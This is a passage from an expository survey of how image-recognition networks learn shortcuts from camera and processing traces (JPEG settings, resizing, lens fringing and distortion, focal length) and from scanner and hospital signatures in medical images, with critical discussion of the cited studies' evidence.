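The clearest evidence that the networks used the trace comes from a second set of test images, which the researchers compressed according to the same assignment as the training images. Accuracy on these images rose with p, while accuracy on the ordinary test images fell. The objects in the two test sets were identical, so the networks must have been using the compression to identify categories.

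Stojnić and colleagues also plotted the embeddings of two categories, with every image saved at two JPEG settings. With ordinary training, the categories formed fairly separate groups and the JPEG settings overlapped. At p = 80%, the categories began to mix. At p = 100%, they were almost completely mixed, and the embeddings separated by JPEG setting instead. The plot covers only two categories, but it gives a sense of how strong the effect can be.

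The result held for two vision transformers, and for a ResNet-50 trained on images whose resizing, rather than compression, depended on the category. In another variant, the team gave a fixed JPEG setting to only some of the categories and randomised the rest. At the same percentage, this made the network more sensitive than the original design did, and they take this to mean that correlations covering whole categories have a stronger effect. But the difference may simply reflect a higher V, because equal percentages don't produce equal correlations in the two designs. Applying the assigned setting to half of the images in every category gives V = 0.5, while applying it to every image in half of the categories gives V = √0.5, or about 0.71.

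### Why networks prefer simple cues

Networks use compression as a cue when classifying images, even though an accurate network could in principle ignore it. A dog's shape, for example, is a far better guide to its breed than the JPEG setting. Research on simplicity bias, the tendency of training to find simple solutions first, helps explain why networks use the weaker cue.

*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) defines a cue's simplicity by the number of straight pieces a classifier needs to use it perfectly. If all positive examples have values above zero and all negative ones below, the classifier needs one piece. If positive and negative examples alternate in five bands along the number line, it needs four. Both cues can predict the label perfectly, but the first is simpler.

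The paper proves a result about a small network with one hidden layer, trained on data containing a one-piece cue, a three-band cue and many columns of noise. Each cue perfectly predicts the label. After a few training steps, the weights on the one-piece cue grow large while those on the three-band cue barely move from their random starting values, even when the three-band cue separates the two classes by a much wider margin.

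Shah and colleagues then tested standard image networks, including a ResNet-50. Each picture had a handwritten digit above a photograph, and a zero always appeared with a car and a one with a truck. The networks reached 100% accuracy, and shuffling the vehicles among the test images didn't change their predictions. Yet one of the networks could tell cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy when it trained on the vehicles alone.

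Networks can rely on a simple cue even when it is less reliable than more complex ones. In another test with artificial data, a network could reach at most 95% accuracy using the simple cue, but 100% using any one of the complex cues. Networks trained with all the cues relied only on the simple one and reached about 95%. When the researchers removed it, the same networks learned the complex cues and reached 100%.

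Hermann and Lampinen (2020) found a similar trade-off in *What shapes feature representations?* They trained a network on 32-digit binary strings that contained an easy cue and a hard one. The hard cue depended on a combination of digits that no linear classifier could detect, and it matched the label 90% of the time. The network relied more on the easy cue even when that cue matched the label only 80% of the time.

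Hermann and Lampinen also offer a way to predict which cue a network will rely on, which is to test which cue is easiest to recover from its embeddings before training. They used images of shapes in different colours and textures. In networks with random weights, the embeddings already contained information about all three properties. Colour was the easiest to recover, followed by shape and then texture. After training, the networks relied more on colour when colour and shape both predicted the label perfectly, and more on shape when shape and texture did.

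Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, distinguish a cue's predictivity (how reliably it indicates the label) from its availability (how easily a network can extract it). They generated pictures containing a circle and a square, each with a colour that gave information about the label. A ResNet-18 favoured the larger object's colour, even when it was the less reliable cue. They also found that the bias towards available cues grew with a network's depth. Under simplifying assumptions, they proved that two-layer networks have this bias when they use a standard nonlinearity, but not when they are purely linear. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports that a shortcut's measured availability rises with its correlation with the label, so the two properties are not fully independent in practice.

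How available a camera trace is to a model is less obvious. JPEG compression affects the whole picture, which should make its trace easy to find, but it changes each pixel only slightly. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues treat both repetition and strength as part of availability, so a JPEG trace is more available because it repeats and less available because it is faint. Evidence from natural photographs suggests that faint patterns can still matter. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) summarises work by Jo and Bengio, who showed that convolutional networks depend heavily on surface statistics of their training images. Filtering the frequencies in those images sharply reduced test accuracy.

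Most of the evidence for simplicity bias, however, comes from artificial or partly artificial data. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) attribute this to the lack of a general definition of a feature, and they define one rigorously only for networks with a single hidden layer. The simple cues in the artificial tests were also far more reliable than JPEG settings are in ImageNet. A network can ignore every vehicle when a digit gives the answer, but it can't rely on JPEG settings in the same way when the correlation is 0.047. This would explain why networks in the artificial tests relied entirely on the simple cue, while JPEG settings only slightly distract an ordinary ResNet-50.

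### What the deeper layers keep

When Stojnić and colleagues probed individual layers of a ResNet-50, the probes already succeeded on the early blocks. A network therefore needs little processing to extract camera traces, which makes them simple in roughly the sense that matters for this theory.

After ordinary training, metadata prediction became less accurate in the deeper blocks, but it kept improving there in the network trained with a strong correlation between JPEG settings and categories. The deeper blocks therefore discarded most of the trace when it was nearly useless for predicting the labels and kept it when it helped.

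Hermann and Lampinen saw a similar pattern with shapes and colours. Training made the property that defined the label easier to recover than in the untrained network, and made the irrelevant properties harder to recover, though they stayed above chance. In the experiment with binary digits, a probe could recover the easy cue with fairly high accuracy even when that cue did not predict the label. A network trained on labels alone may therefore retain some camera information because training never removed it completely.

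Predicting metadata above chance does not prove that labels or captions made the camera trace useful to the model. A probe on an untrained encoder would show how much camera information is present before training, but neither Ramos and colleagues nor Stojnić and colleagues report one.

As the correlation between JPEG settings and the categories grew stronger, probes also became better at predicting the amount of resizing, the camera make and the aperture, which the researchers had not tied to the categories. The resizing trace changed across the layers in the same way as the JPEG trace, and persisted in the deeper blocks. Stojnić and colleagues conclude that the network learned to rely on low-level traces in general.

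A likely reason is that different kinds of processing have similar effects on a picture. Strong compression removes fine patterns, and so does enlarging a small image. Apertures differ in how much they blur the background, and makers differ in how much they sharpen. If a network learns to measure fine detail because the JPEG setting affects it, the network can use the same measurement for all of these attributes. A correlation with one attribute could therefore explain sensitivity to several.

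### Captions and camera settings

For acquisition metadata, Stojnić and colleagues changed which images they selected, not the images themselves. They built three subsets of Re-LAION-2B, each with 6.4 million images. Each metadata label combined camera maker, aperture, exposure time and ISO.

| Subset | How they selected the images | V |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker | For each combination, reduce every topic to the size of the rarest | 0.166 |
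| Baseline | Choose at random | 0.255 |
| Stronger | For each combination, keep only its 40 most common topics | 0.396 |

These values are not comparable with the ones for ImageNet, because they describe different metadata and different categories.

Stojnić and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on each subset with CLIP's loss. The stronger subset consistently produced higher semantic distraction than the baseline, and the weaker one tended to produce lower. Two other network designs gave similar results. Metadata prediction showed no clear pattern, but the team considers distraction the more important measure.

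That is reasonable if the question is what harm the traces do. It is weaker evidence that the correlation made the network encode more camera information, because recognition changed too. The networks trained on the stronger subset were the worst at recognising content, and those trained on the weaker subset were the best. Distraction can rise because the trace has grown or because the content signal has shrunk. An encoder that recognises content less well would have more near-ties between right and wrong pictures, so the same trace would cause more distraction.

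The subsets also differ in variety, because limiting each combination of settings to 40 topics removes some of it. This could weaken recognition for reasons unrelated to cameras. Stojnić and colleagues found that the most common topics remained common in all three subsets, so the subject matter didn't change completely, but there is still less variety within each camera setting. The ImageNet experiment with JPEG settings doesn't have this problem, since it uses the same photographs throughout and both measures rise together. The evidence for causation is therefore strong for compression and resizing with category labels, and weaker for camera settings with captions.

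### Networks trained on generated images

Stojnić and colleagues also trained a network on pictures from Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images from text. No camera took these pictures, and the team saved all of them with the same high-quality JPEG settings. They expected the resulting network to be less sensitive to metadata, but it was about as sensitive as one trained on photographs:

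| Measure | Chance | Photographs | Generated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metadata prediction, JPEG | 16.7% | 37.3% | 29.9% |
| Metadata prediction, resizing | 33.3% | 63.4% | 61.6% |
| Distraction, JPEG (points) | – | 2.7 | 2.0 |
| Distraction, resizing (points) | – | 4.2 | 6.1 |

They suggest that the generator had learned to imitate camera traces along with the subjects those traces usually accompany. For example, a generator trained on football pictures with blurred backgrounds would draw football with blurred backgrounds. This explanation is plausible, and traces of that kind would survive uniform compression.

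Variation in JPEG settings within each category may also matter, in addition to correlation between settings and categories. The network trained on generated images never saw the same category with different JPEG settings, so nothing in its training encouraged it to treat those settings as irrelevant. The ResNet-50 trained with p = 0 saw every category with all 22 settings, and its JPEG prediction was close to chance. The results were very different even though neither training set had a deliberate correlation between JPEG settings and categories.

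This also complicates another of the paper's inferences. The network trained on ordinary ImageNet encoded more JPEG information than the one trained with p = 0, and Stojnić and colleagues take this to confirm that ordinary ImageNet contains correlations between JPEG settings and categories. But the recompression that removed those correlations also spread 22 settings evenly across every category, and either change could have lowered the score. Measuring V for traces in the generated images, or training on those images after compressing them at random, would help separate the two explanations.

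### Differences that correlation does not explain

Correlation in the training data can't be the whole explanation, because encoders trained on the same data differ in sensitivity. Ramos and colleagues' supervised ConvNeXts and vision transformers were all trained on ImageNet-21k, but processing traces affected the ConvNeXts more strongly. The ConvNeXts also take larger images and have a different design and training recipe. Any of these differences could determine how much of an available trace a network picks up.

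Self-supervised encoders train without labels or captions, but Stojnić and colleagues point out that camera traces can still help them. Two crops of one photograph share the same camera and compression, so detecting these makes it easier to match the crops. Yet DINO and MoCo, which learn by matching crops, have embeddings that are among the least affected by traces. Heavy image alterations during training are a likely reason, since Ramos and colleagues found that adding them to CLIP's training greatly reduced the processing traces in its embeddings.

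Training on captions may also reward camera information more directly than training on labels does. Some captions describe how a picture was made, with phrases such as "macro shot" or "long exposure". The lens or exposure time is then part of the caption's meaning, so training rewards the encoder for detecting it. Grouping captions into topics measures how subjects correlate with settings, but it doesn't isolate the effect of these phrases. They could contribute to the high sensitivity of vision-language encoders even if the encoders learn no shortcut.

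SigLIP is the hardest model to explain with either account. Like CLIP, it learns from captions and trains without heavy image alterations, yet Ramos and colleagues found that it encodes less JPEG information. Its loss scores each image-caption pair separately, whereas CLIP's compares the captions in a batch against one another. That difference alone shouldn't make traces useless, because evidence of a long lens still makes a football caption more likely to fit. SigLIP's training images may have weaker correlations between traces and captions, or may have been processed more uniformly before training. Researchers outside Google can't check because Google has not released WebLI, SigLIP's training dataset.

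## Lens distortion and colour fringing as learned cues

When a network is trained on labels or captions, a camera trace is useful to it only if the trace correlates with the subject of the photograph. Other training tasks can make a trace useful in any photograph where it is visible. Doersch, Gupta and Efros discovered this by accident in *Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning by Context Prediction* (2015). They wanted a network to learn about objects without labels, so they gave it two square patches from the same photograph and trained it to predict which of eight positions the second patch had relative to the first. A network that recognises a cat's ear and chin can use this to predict that the chin belongs below the ear. In some photographs, however, the network could find the answer from coloured fringes left by the lens.

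### How fringes reveal a patch's position

The team had expected simpler shortcuts. A line that continues from one patch into the next shows how the two fit together, so they left a gap of 48 pixels between the 96-pixel patches and shifted each patch at random by up to seven pixels. Neither precaution affects fringing. Some cameras shrink one colour, usually green, slightly towards the centre of the picture:

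shift of green = −s × (x, y)

Here x and y are a point's distances in pixels to the right of the centre and above it, and s is the amount of shrinkage. If s is 0.003, green moves 0.6 pixels right and 0.3 down in a patch 200 pixels left of the centre and 100 above it. In a patch 144 pixels further right, it moves only 0.17 pixels right and again 0.3 down. The difference between the two shifts shows that the second patch lies directly to the right of the first. The network can use this cue without an estimate of how strong a particular lens's fringing is, as long as green usually shrinks inwards.

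Doersch and colleagues noticed that the nearest neighbours of some patches came from the same part of the frame, whatever the patches showed. To confirm the cause, they trained another network to predict a single patch's coordinates. On the 10% of photographs where it did best, its average error was 0.255, compared with 0.371 for always guessing the centre. After they removed the colour differences between green and magenta, the error on the best 10% rose to 0.321.

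The comparison with 0.371 is too generous to the network, because that figure comes from guesses on all the photographs, while the network is scored only on its best ones. The network can also infer some positions from content, since sky is usually at the top. The rise from 0.255 to 0.321 is better evidence, because people can hardly see the colour change that caused it.

In *Dissecting Image Crops*, Van Hoorick and Vondrick (2020) tested the cue more directly. They divided high-resolution Flickr photographs into 16 cells and trained a network to identify the cell from a small patch. The network was right about 21% of the time, against 6% for guessing, and did best on detailed patches with visible fringes. When they exaggerated the inward shift of green in 3,500 test photographs, accuracy rose considerably, so the network must have been using the shift. The same change had no effect on a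 network that received only a thumbnail 224 pixels wide. With s at 0.003, green moves six pixels at the edge of a photograph 4,000 pixels wide, but only a third of a pixel in the thumbnail.

### Removing the fringes

Doersch and colleagues tried two remedies. The first, projection, removes the green–magenta part of every pixel's colour:

new colour = (R, G, B) − ((2G − R − B) ÷ 6) × (−1, 2, −1)

A greenish pixel of (100, 130, 100) becomes a grey (110, 110, 110). The second remedy, colour dropping, keeps one randomly chosen colour channel of each patch and replaces the other two with faint noise.

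They then retrained the networks to find objects in PASCAL VOC, a standard collection of photographs with 20 kinds of object. The network trained with projection scored 45.7 out of 100 and the one trained with colour dropping scored 46.3, compared with 39.8 for a network with no training on patches. They did not report a score for a network trained on patches with the fringes left in, so these results don't show how much the shortcut lowered the score.

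Noroozi and Favaro (2016), in *Unsupervised Learning of Visual Representations by Solving Jigsaw Puzzles*, trained a network to put nine shuffled tiles back in order. They used only the central square of each photograph, made 30% of the training images grey, and randomly shifted the colour channels of each tile by up to two pixels. The network solved 89% of the puzzles without the shifts and 88% with them. Fringing therefore helped little with the puzzles, but the shifts improved object detection by 1.5 points. Matching edges was a much stronger shortcut. With no gap between the tiles, the network solved 98% of the puzzles, and detection fell by almost five points.

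Noroozi, Pirsiavash and Favaro (2017), in *Representation Learning by Learning to Count*, trained a network to count features so that the counts for the four quarters of a picture added up to the count for a shrunken copy of the whole. Colour fringes point diagonally in a quarter but spread from the middle in the whole picture, so a network can tell the two apart, apply a different rule to each, and get the sums right without counting anything meaningful. The team trained on 67% grey and 33% colour images to make this shortcut harder.

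Grey images and colour dropping also prevent a network from learning colour patterns. Mundhenk, Ho and Chen (2017), in *Improvements to context based self-supervised learning*, blurred the colour information but not the brightness. This removes thin fringes but keeps larger areas of colour, such as a bird's red breast. Doersch and Zisserman (2017), in *Multi-task Self-Supervised Visual Learning*, replaced colour dropping with grey images, mainly to make the input resemble that of another task.

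| Work | Change | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noroozi and Favaro | add random channel shifts | VOC detection | 51.1 | 52.6 |
| Noroozi and colleagues | all colour to mixed | VOC detection | 48.2 | 51.4 |
| Noroozi and colleagues | all grey to mixed | VOC detection | 50.4 | 51.4 |
| Mundhenk and colleagues | colour dropping to colour blurring | VOC classification | 63.6 | 65.0 |
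| Mundhenk and colleagues | colour dropping to colour blurring | bird species | 62.3 | 64.3 |
| Doersch and Zisserman | colour dropping to grey | VOC detection | 66.8 | 66.2 |
| Doersch and Zisserman | colour dropping to grey | ImageNet, right label in top five | 59.2 | 62.3 |

Only the first two rows compare training with and without a remedy, and the grey images in the second row remove more than fringing, since they also stop a network from relying on simple colour statistics. The other rows compare one remedy with another or measure what is lost by removing colour altogether. Fringing probably made these networks somewhat worse at recognising objects, but the loss seems to have been a few points at most.

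Mundhenk and colleagues also turned some pictures upside down and required the network to work out both how the patches were arranged and which way up the picture was. Fringing is symmetrical about the centre, so it looks the same after a half turn. A network that used only fringes would therefore be wrong half the time, or three quarters of the time if quarter turns were included. Adding half turns raised the VOC score from 66.8 to 68.4, though practice at recognising objects upside down may account for some of the gain.

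### Recovering the bend of a lens

A lens also bends straight lines, by an amount that depends on k₁ in the distortion formula given earlier. Zheng and colleagues tested whether embeddings contain information about this distortion. They distorted photographs from the Dresden and RAISE collections using random values of k₁ between −0.4 and 0, divided that range into 20 classes, and trained a linear probe to predict the class. All the encoders had the same architecture, ResNet-50.

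| What the encoder learned from | Dresden | RAISE |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 5% | 5% |
| Captions (CLIP) | 21% | 22% |
| ImageNet labels | 23% | 24% |
| Altered copies of images (MoCo) | 24% | 28% |
| Unaltered crops of the same photograph | 28% | 32% |
| EXIF text | 31% | 35% |

As with camera make, a modest score can come from coarse information. Each class covers a range of only 0.02, so an embedding that narrowed k₁ to a range of 0.1, or five classes, would let a probe reach 20%, close to CLIP's result. The researchers chose the bend at random, so the probe could not infer it from a picture's subject. But bending a picture also resamples its pixels, which softens it, and the probe may have picked up some of that softness as well as the curved lines.

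The encoder trained on EXIF text, which Zheng and colleagues also used to detect composite images, did best. EXIF records don't usually contain k₁, but they do contain the camera model and focal length, which are related to distortion. Most of the improvement didn't require EXIF text, though. The encoder trained to match crops of the same photograph used no metadata and still scored 7 to 10 points higher than CLIP, probably because the crops share camera traces that help to match them.

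CLIP comes last here, whereas vision-language encoders revealed JPEG settings best in the tests by Ramos and colleagues. The comparison is loose because the two studies used different sets of encoders. Still, an encoder can be very sensitive to one trace and much less sensitive to another, which a single score for "camera sensitivity" would hide.

### A study that found little role for the lens

*Camera Bias in a Fine Grained Classification Task* (Jackson, Bonner and colleagues, 2020) reached a very different conclusion about which traces matter. The network had to identify which of two manufacturers had made a shampoo bottle, using small differences in the batch code printed on its underside. The researchers collected 3,090 images, each 1024 × 1024 pixels, with five phones (an iPhone, a Huawei, a Samsung, a Redmi and a Vivo). Four people took the photographs in one room under controlled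 lighting, and each photographed both manufacturers' bottles equally often with every phone.

The team could then link camera to manufacturer by leaving out some of the images. With the full training set, a ResNet-34 identified the manufacturer correctly in 97.4% of test images. They then trained it on pictures of the first manufacturer's bottles taken only with the iPhone and Samsung, and of the second's taken only with the Huawei and Redmi. Accuracy on the balanced test set fell to 50.5%, about the same as guessing. The network assigned every iPhone and Samsung picture to the first manufacturer and nearly every Huawei and Redmi picture to the second. In another test, they trained only on iPhone and Samsung pictures but included both manufacturers equally for each phone. Accuracy was then 95.7%, and the network also did well on the three phones it had never seen, so breaking the link between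 camera and label was enough without adding more cameras.

Jackson and colleagues tested which trace revealed the phone by training networks to identify it, removing a different kind of information each time. Random guessing would be correct 20% of the time.

| Images | ResNet-34 | Range across five networks |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 99.9% | 91.3–99.9% |
| Random hue, saturation, contrast and brightness | 99.2% | 76.8–99.8% |
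| Black-and-white outlines of the printed dots | 22.9% | 18.6–38.4% |
| Random 32 × 32 pixel crops | 66.5% | 66.5–94.8% |
| Trained on left halves, tested on right halves | 99.2% | 81.8–99.9% |

Randomising the colours hardly affected most of the networks, so overall colour was not essential. Greyscale images gave similar results, which is evidence against colour fringing as the cue. Crops of 32 × 32 pixels were often enough to identify the phone, though they are too small to show much lens distortion. The fixed sensor pattern K is also an unlikely explanation, because it differs between the left and right halves of an image. By elimination, the team considered the phones' own processing, such as sharpening and compression, the most likely source, but they did not regard their results as conclusive.

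The black-and-white test is the paper's main evidence against lens distortion, but it is weaker than it looks. Distortion would shift the printed dots, and the networks could hardly identify the phone from the dots. But they could hardly identify the manufacturer from them either. ResNet-34 scored 48.9% on that task, where guessing gives 50%. Converting the images to black and white evidently destroyed information the networks needed, perhaps including small shifts in the dots' positions. The images were also tight crops around the batch code. If the code was near the middle of the original photographs, as seems likely, the crops contained little distortion or fringing even before conversion.

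### Which trace is useful depends on the task

Even if Jackson and colleagues are right about their phones, their results don't contradict the findings about fringing. A network that has to work out the relative position of two patches from one photograph needs a trace that varies across the frame. Fringing varies this way because its direction and strength depend on the distance from the centre. Sharpening and compression are roughly the same everywhere in the photograph, so they don't show which patch is on the left.

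To separate one phone from another, a network needs a trace that differs between phones and appears throughout the frame. Fine texture from the phone's processing fits this well. Jackson and colleagues mapped where in the frame their small crops succeeded and found that, on average, no part worked better than the rest. Colour fringing would be a poor cue for this task because it almost vanishes near the centre and requires visible edges.

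The interpolation method used to resize a picture is another example, although it had almost no effect in the nearest-neighbour tests. In the counting task, only the copy of the whole picture was shrunk, so any mark left by shrinking could distinguish it from the quarters. Noroozi and colleagues trained one network using only Lanczos shrinking. Its counting error was 0.19 when they tested it with the same method and 1.02 with bilinear shrinking. Choosing randomly among four methods during training reduced this dependence and raised the object detection score from 49.2, for the best single method, to 51.4.

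### Estimating the camera and distance from one image

Some applications need information about the lens, which calibration provides by measuring how a camera maps the world onto its pixels. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes the usual method, which is to photograph a checkerboard from several angles and calculate the focal length, optical centre and distortion. Nobody can do this for a web photograph whose camera is unknown, so researchers have trained networks such as DeepFocal and GeoCalib to estimate the camera's properties from a single image. One clue is perspective. The edges of a box converge strongly in a picture taken close up with a short focal length, but stay nearly parallel in a picture taken from far away with a long focal length.

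Focal length matters most when a model has to estimate distances in metres, which researchers call metric depth. For a simple camera,

height in the image = f × real height ÷ distance

where f is the focal length in pixels. With f = 1,000, a car 1.5 metres tall and 15 metres away is 100 pixels tall in the image. So is a toy car 15 centimetres tall and 1.5 metres away. A model can usually recognise the real car from its details and surroundings, and it may know roughly how tall cars are. But that isn't enough to calculate the distance. If f is 2,000 instead, the same 100 pixels put the real car 30 metres away. The model needs both the size of the object and the focal length.

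An EXIF record gives the focal length in millimetres, which has to be combined with the sensor's width:

f in pixels = f in millimetres × image width in pixels ÷ sensor width in millimetres

For an image 4,000 pixels wide, a 4 mm lens on a phone sensor 5 mm wide has a focal length f of 3,200 pixels, as does a 28.8 mm lens on a full-size sensor 36 mm wide. Cropping and resizing also change f in pixels, and the recorded values may not reflect this. A model that can estimate f from the picture itself avoids these problems.

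Current methods differ in where they get the focal length. Metric3D requires the user to supply it. During training, it converts every image to a standard camera, and the network learns distances for that camera. It then converts the network's estimate back to the real camera. If the standard f is 1,000 and the estimate is 15 metres, the converted distance for a camera with f = 2,000 is 30 metres. *What the Averages Hide* (2026) points out that an error in the focal length causes the same proportional error in the distance, so supplying 2,200 by mistake would give 33 metres. DepthVLM, a 2026 model, resizes the picture instead. It would halve a picture with f = 2,000, reducing f to 1,000 and the car's height to 50 pixels. The correct distance for the smaller picture is still 30 metres, so the estimate needs no conversion.

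Other models estimate the camera's parameters themselves. Depth Pro predicts the field of view, and UniDepth predicts the direction from which light reached each pixel. *MetricAnything* (2026) presents a model that predicts a three-dimensional position for every pixel and calculates the focal length from those positions. If it places a point 5 metres away and half a metre to the right, and that point appears 100 pixels right of the centre, then the focal length f must be 100 × 5 ÷ 0.5, or 1,000 pixels. Different pixels give different values, so the method finds the focal length that best fits all of them.

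Lens distortion can cause errors in this calculation. With k₁ = −0.2, as in the earlier example, a focal length estimated from a single corner point would be 20% too short. *Efficient 3D Content Reconstruction and Generation* (2026) found that incorrect distortion directly affected focal length estimates from several views of a scene, so it corrects the distortion first.

*Zoom In, Scale Out* (2026) uses cropping to test whether depth models handle focal length correctly. Suppose someone cuts out the middle half of the picture with f = 1,000 and enlarges it to the original size. The car is now 200 pixels tall and f is 2,000, so the correct distance is still 15 metres. A model that judges distance by apparent size and keeps the old focal length would answer 7.5 metres. The paper reports that metric depth models mistake this kind of digital zoom for moving closer. *What the Averages Hide* also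 finds that these models still fail in everyday scenes, mostly because they get the overall scale wrong.

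## Scanners and hospitals in medical images

Hospitals differ in their X-ray machines and their mix of patients, so the machine that took an image can help predict the diagnosis. Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, for example, used portable machines from Konica Minolta on its wards and from Fujifilm in its emergency department. Pneumonia was more common in the ward images (41.1%) than in the emergency ones (32.8%). A network trained on these images can lower its loss by detecting the manufacturer, just as a network trained on sports photographs can by detecting a long lens.

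Mistakes matter more in medical imaging because a sick patient may go untreated. They are also easy to miss when the test images come from the same hospitals as the training images, because using the hospital to predict disease then raises the test score. Disease rates really do differ between those hospitals, so ignoring the difference can reduce accuracy there, but relying on it doesn't help with patients elsewhere.

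### Pneumonia in chest X-rays

The Mount Sinai figures come from *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018), an early test of whether X-ray networks work at outside hospitals. The study collected 158,323 frontal chest X-rays from three sources. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) supplied 112,120, of which 1.2% showed pneumonia. Mount Sinai supplied 42,396 (34.2% with pneumonia), and a network of hospitals in Indiana supplied 3,807 (1.0%).

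The team trained a standard network, DenseNet-121, on images from NIH, from Mount Sinai, or from both, and used images from Indiana only for testing. They scored each version by its AUC, which is the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen patient with pneumonia above a randomly chosen patient without it, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Training images | NIH test | Mount Sinai test | NIH and Mount Sinai pooled | Indiana test |
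|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The networks trained at one hospital scored 0.055 and 0.085 lower when tested at the other. Neither did significantly worse at Indiana. The network trained on both hospitals scored 0.931 on the pooled test, but only 0.733 and 0.805 when the two hospitals were tested separately. The pooled test is easier because most of the sick patients are at Mount Sinai and most of the healthy ones are at NIH, so knowing the hospital is often enough to rank a sick patient above a healthy one. Ranking patients by hospital alone scored 0.861.

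At Indiana, the same network's score fell to 0.815. That was still the highest of the three results there, so pooling the hospitals didn't obviously make the network worse for outside patients, but it made the internal test a poor guide to how well the network would work elsewhere.

Zech and colleagues then controlled the disease rates. They drew five groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5% while changing how the cases were divided between the hospitals. The third column below is calculated from those rates.

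| Rate at NIH | Rate at Mount Sinai | AUC from the hospital alone | AUC, both hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The network did better internally when the hospital was a stronger predictor of the diagnosis, but it did not improve at Indiana. The decline at Indiana is less certain than the internal gain, because Indiana had only 39 cases of pneumonia. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.645 to 0.819 for the balanced group and from 0.552 to 0.730 for the last group.

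A separate network correctly identified the hospital for 99.95% of NIH images, 99.98% of Mount Sinai images and 95.6% of Indiana images. One cue was the metal marker that technicians place in the picture to show left and right, which differs between hospitals, but the network didn't depend on it. When the team divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of about 36 regions were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. This probably overstates how widespread the cues are, because each region in the network's last layer also receives information from the surrounding picture.

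Another network correctly distinguished Mount Sinai's ward images from its emergency images in all 6,254 attempts. It could do this because the hospital's archive stored the Fujifilm images with black and white reversed. The researchers noticed the reversal only when they looked through the images by hand.

The hospitals also differed in their patients and labels. Most Mount Sinai images came from inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, while all the Indiana patients were outpatients. Mount Sinai images were also labeled as pneumonia when a radiologist mentioned it only as a possibility. The drop in performance at outside hospitals therefore can't be attributed to the scanners alone.

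### Stains, scanners and the TCGA archive

Pathologists diagnose most cancers from thin slices of tissue. A laboratory cuts the tissue, stains it purple and pink, and scans the slide. Software then divides the very large scan into small tiles for an encoder to process. Laboratories differ at every step, so a medical centre's signature in the images reflects its staining and preparation as well as its scanner.

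Many pathology encoders learned from The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a public archive with slides from more than 140 institutions. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) points out that each of TCGA's source codes stands for one institution paired with one cancer type. Recognising the code therefore reveals the cancer type, and recognising the cancer type narrows down the possible codes. As a result, high accuracy at predicting source codes doesn't prove that a model has detected the laboratory. A fair test needs several cancer types from each institution and several institutions for each cancer type.

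De Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, built such a test from TCGA. They chose five cancer types and five centres, found slides for 20 of the 25 combinations, and took 100 tiles from each. For every tile they found the 50 nearest neighbours in an encoder's embeddings and calculated

robustness index = neighbours with the same cancer type ÷ neighbours from the same centre

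If 30 neighbours share the cancer type and 40 share the centre, the index is 0.75. Of the ten publicly available encoders tested, only Virchow2 scored above 1, at 1.2, and Phikon-v2 scored lowest, at 0.74. Linear classifiers identified the centre from these encoders' embeddings with 93% to 99% accuracy, but never exceeded 83% for the cancer type. For an additional, smaller encoder designed for robustness, accuracy was only 69% for the centre, but also only 49% for the cancer type.

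The centre also influenced the mistakes. When a nearest-neighbour classifier chose the wrong cancer type, de Jong and colleagues checked which centres the misleading neighbours came from. If the centre had no influence, 20% would have come from the same centre as the misclassified tile. For Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest misleading neighbours did.

On this dataset, even an encoder that produced random numbers would score about 1 on the index, because a random neighbour is as likely to share a tile's cancer type as its medical centre. Neighbours that share both also count in both the numerator and the denominator, which pulls the score towards 1 without showing whether cancer type or centre led the encoder to place the tiles close together.

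### PathoROB and the robustness margin

A larger benchmark, PathoROB, changed the formula to remove the ambiguous neighbours. Kömen, de Jong and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology*, used it to test 20 encoders on 28 types of tissue or cancer from 34 medical centres. Its index is

robustness index = SO ÷ (SO + OS)

SO is the number of neighbours with the same tissue type from another centre, and OS is the number with another tissue type from the same centre. Suppose a tile has 11 neighbours, of which six share both properties, one shares neither, three are SO and one is OS. The index is then 3/(3 + 1) = 0.75. A value of 1 would mean that no neighbours from the same centre had a different tissue type.

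No encoder reached 1. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), a later benchmark for prostate cancer, reports that the scores ranged from 0.463 to 0.877. BIFOLD, the Berlin research institute where several of PathoROB's developers work, reports that the hospital could be identified from the embeddings with 88% to 98% accuracy. It also describes a model that labelled a clearly malignant tile as normal with high confidence because it came from a hospital the model associated with healthy tissue.

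*A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models* (Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens, 2026) found that the new index left out most tiles in Camelyon, PathoROB's set of lymph-node tiles from two Dutch hospitals. The set comes from the same source collection as the Camelyon17 benchmark. The index uses each tile's 11 nearest neighbours there, but most of these are uninformative because they share both the tile's tissue type and its hospital. The first informative neighbour typically appeared at about rank 149. Depending on the encoder, only 10% to 46% of tiles contributed to the score, and different encoders were scored on different tiles.

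Their alternative keeps searching until it has found the five nearest neighbours of each informative kind. It then compares the average distances:

margin = (distance to OS − distance to SO) ÷ (distance to OS + distance to SO)

If a tile's nearest neighbours with the same tissue from the other hospital are 0.2 away, and its nearest neighbours with different tissue from its own hospital are 0.3 away, its margin is 0.2. A negative margin means that the tile is closer to different tissue from its own hospital than to the same tissue from the other one. The median margin over all tiles summarises the encoder.

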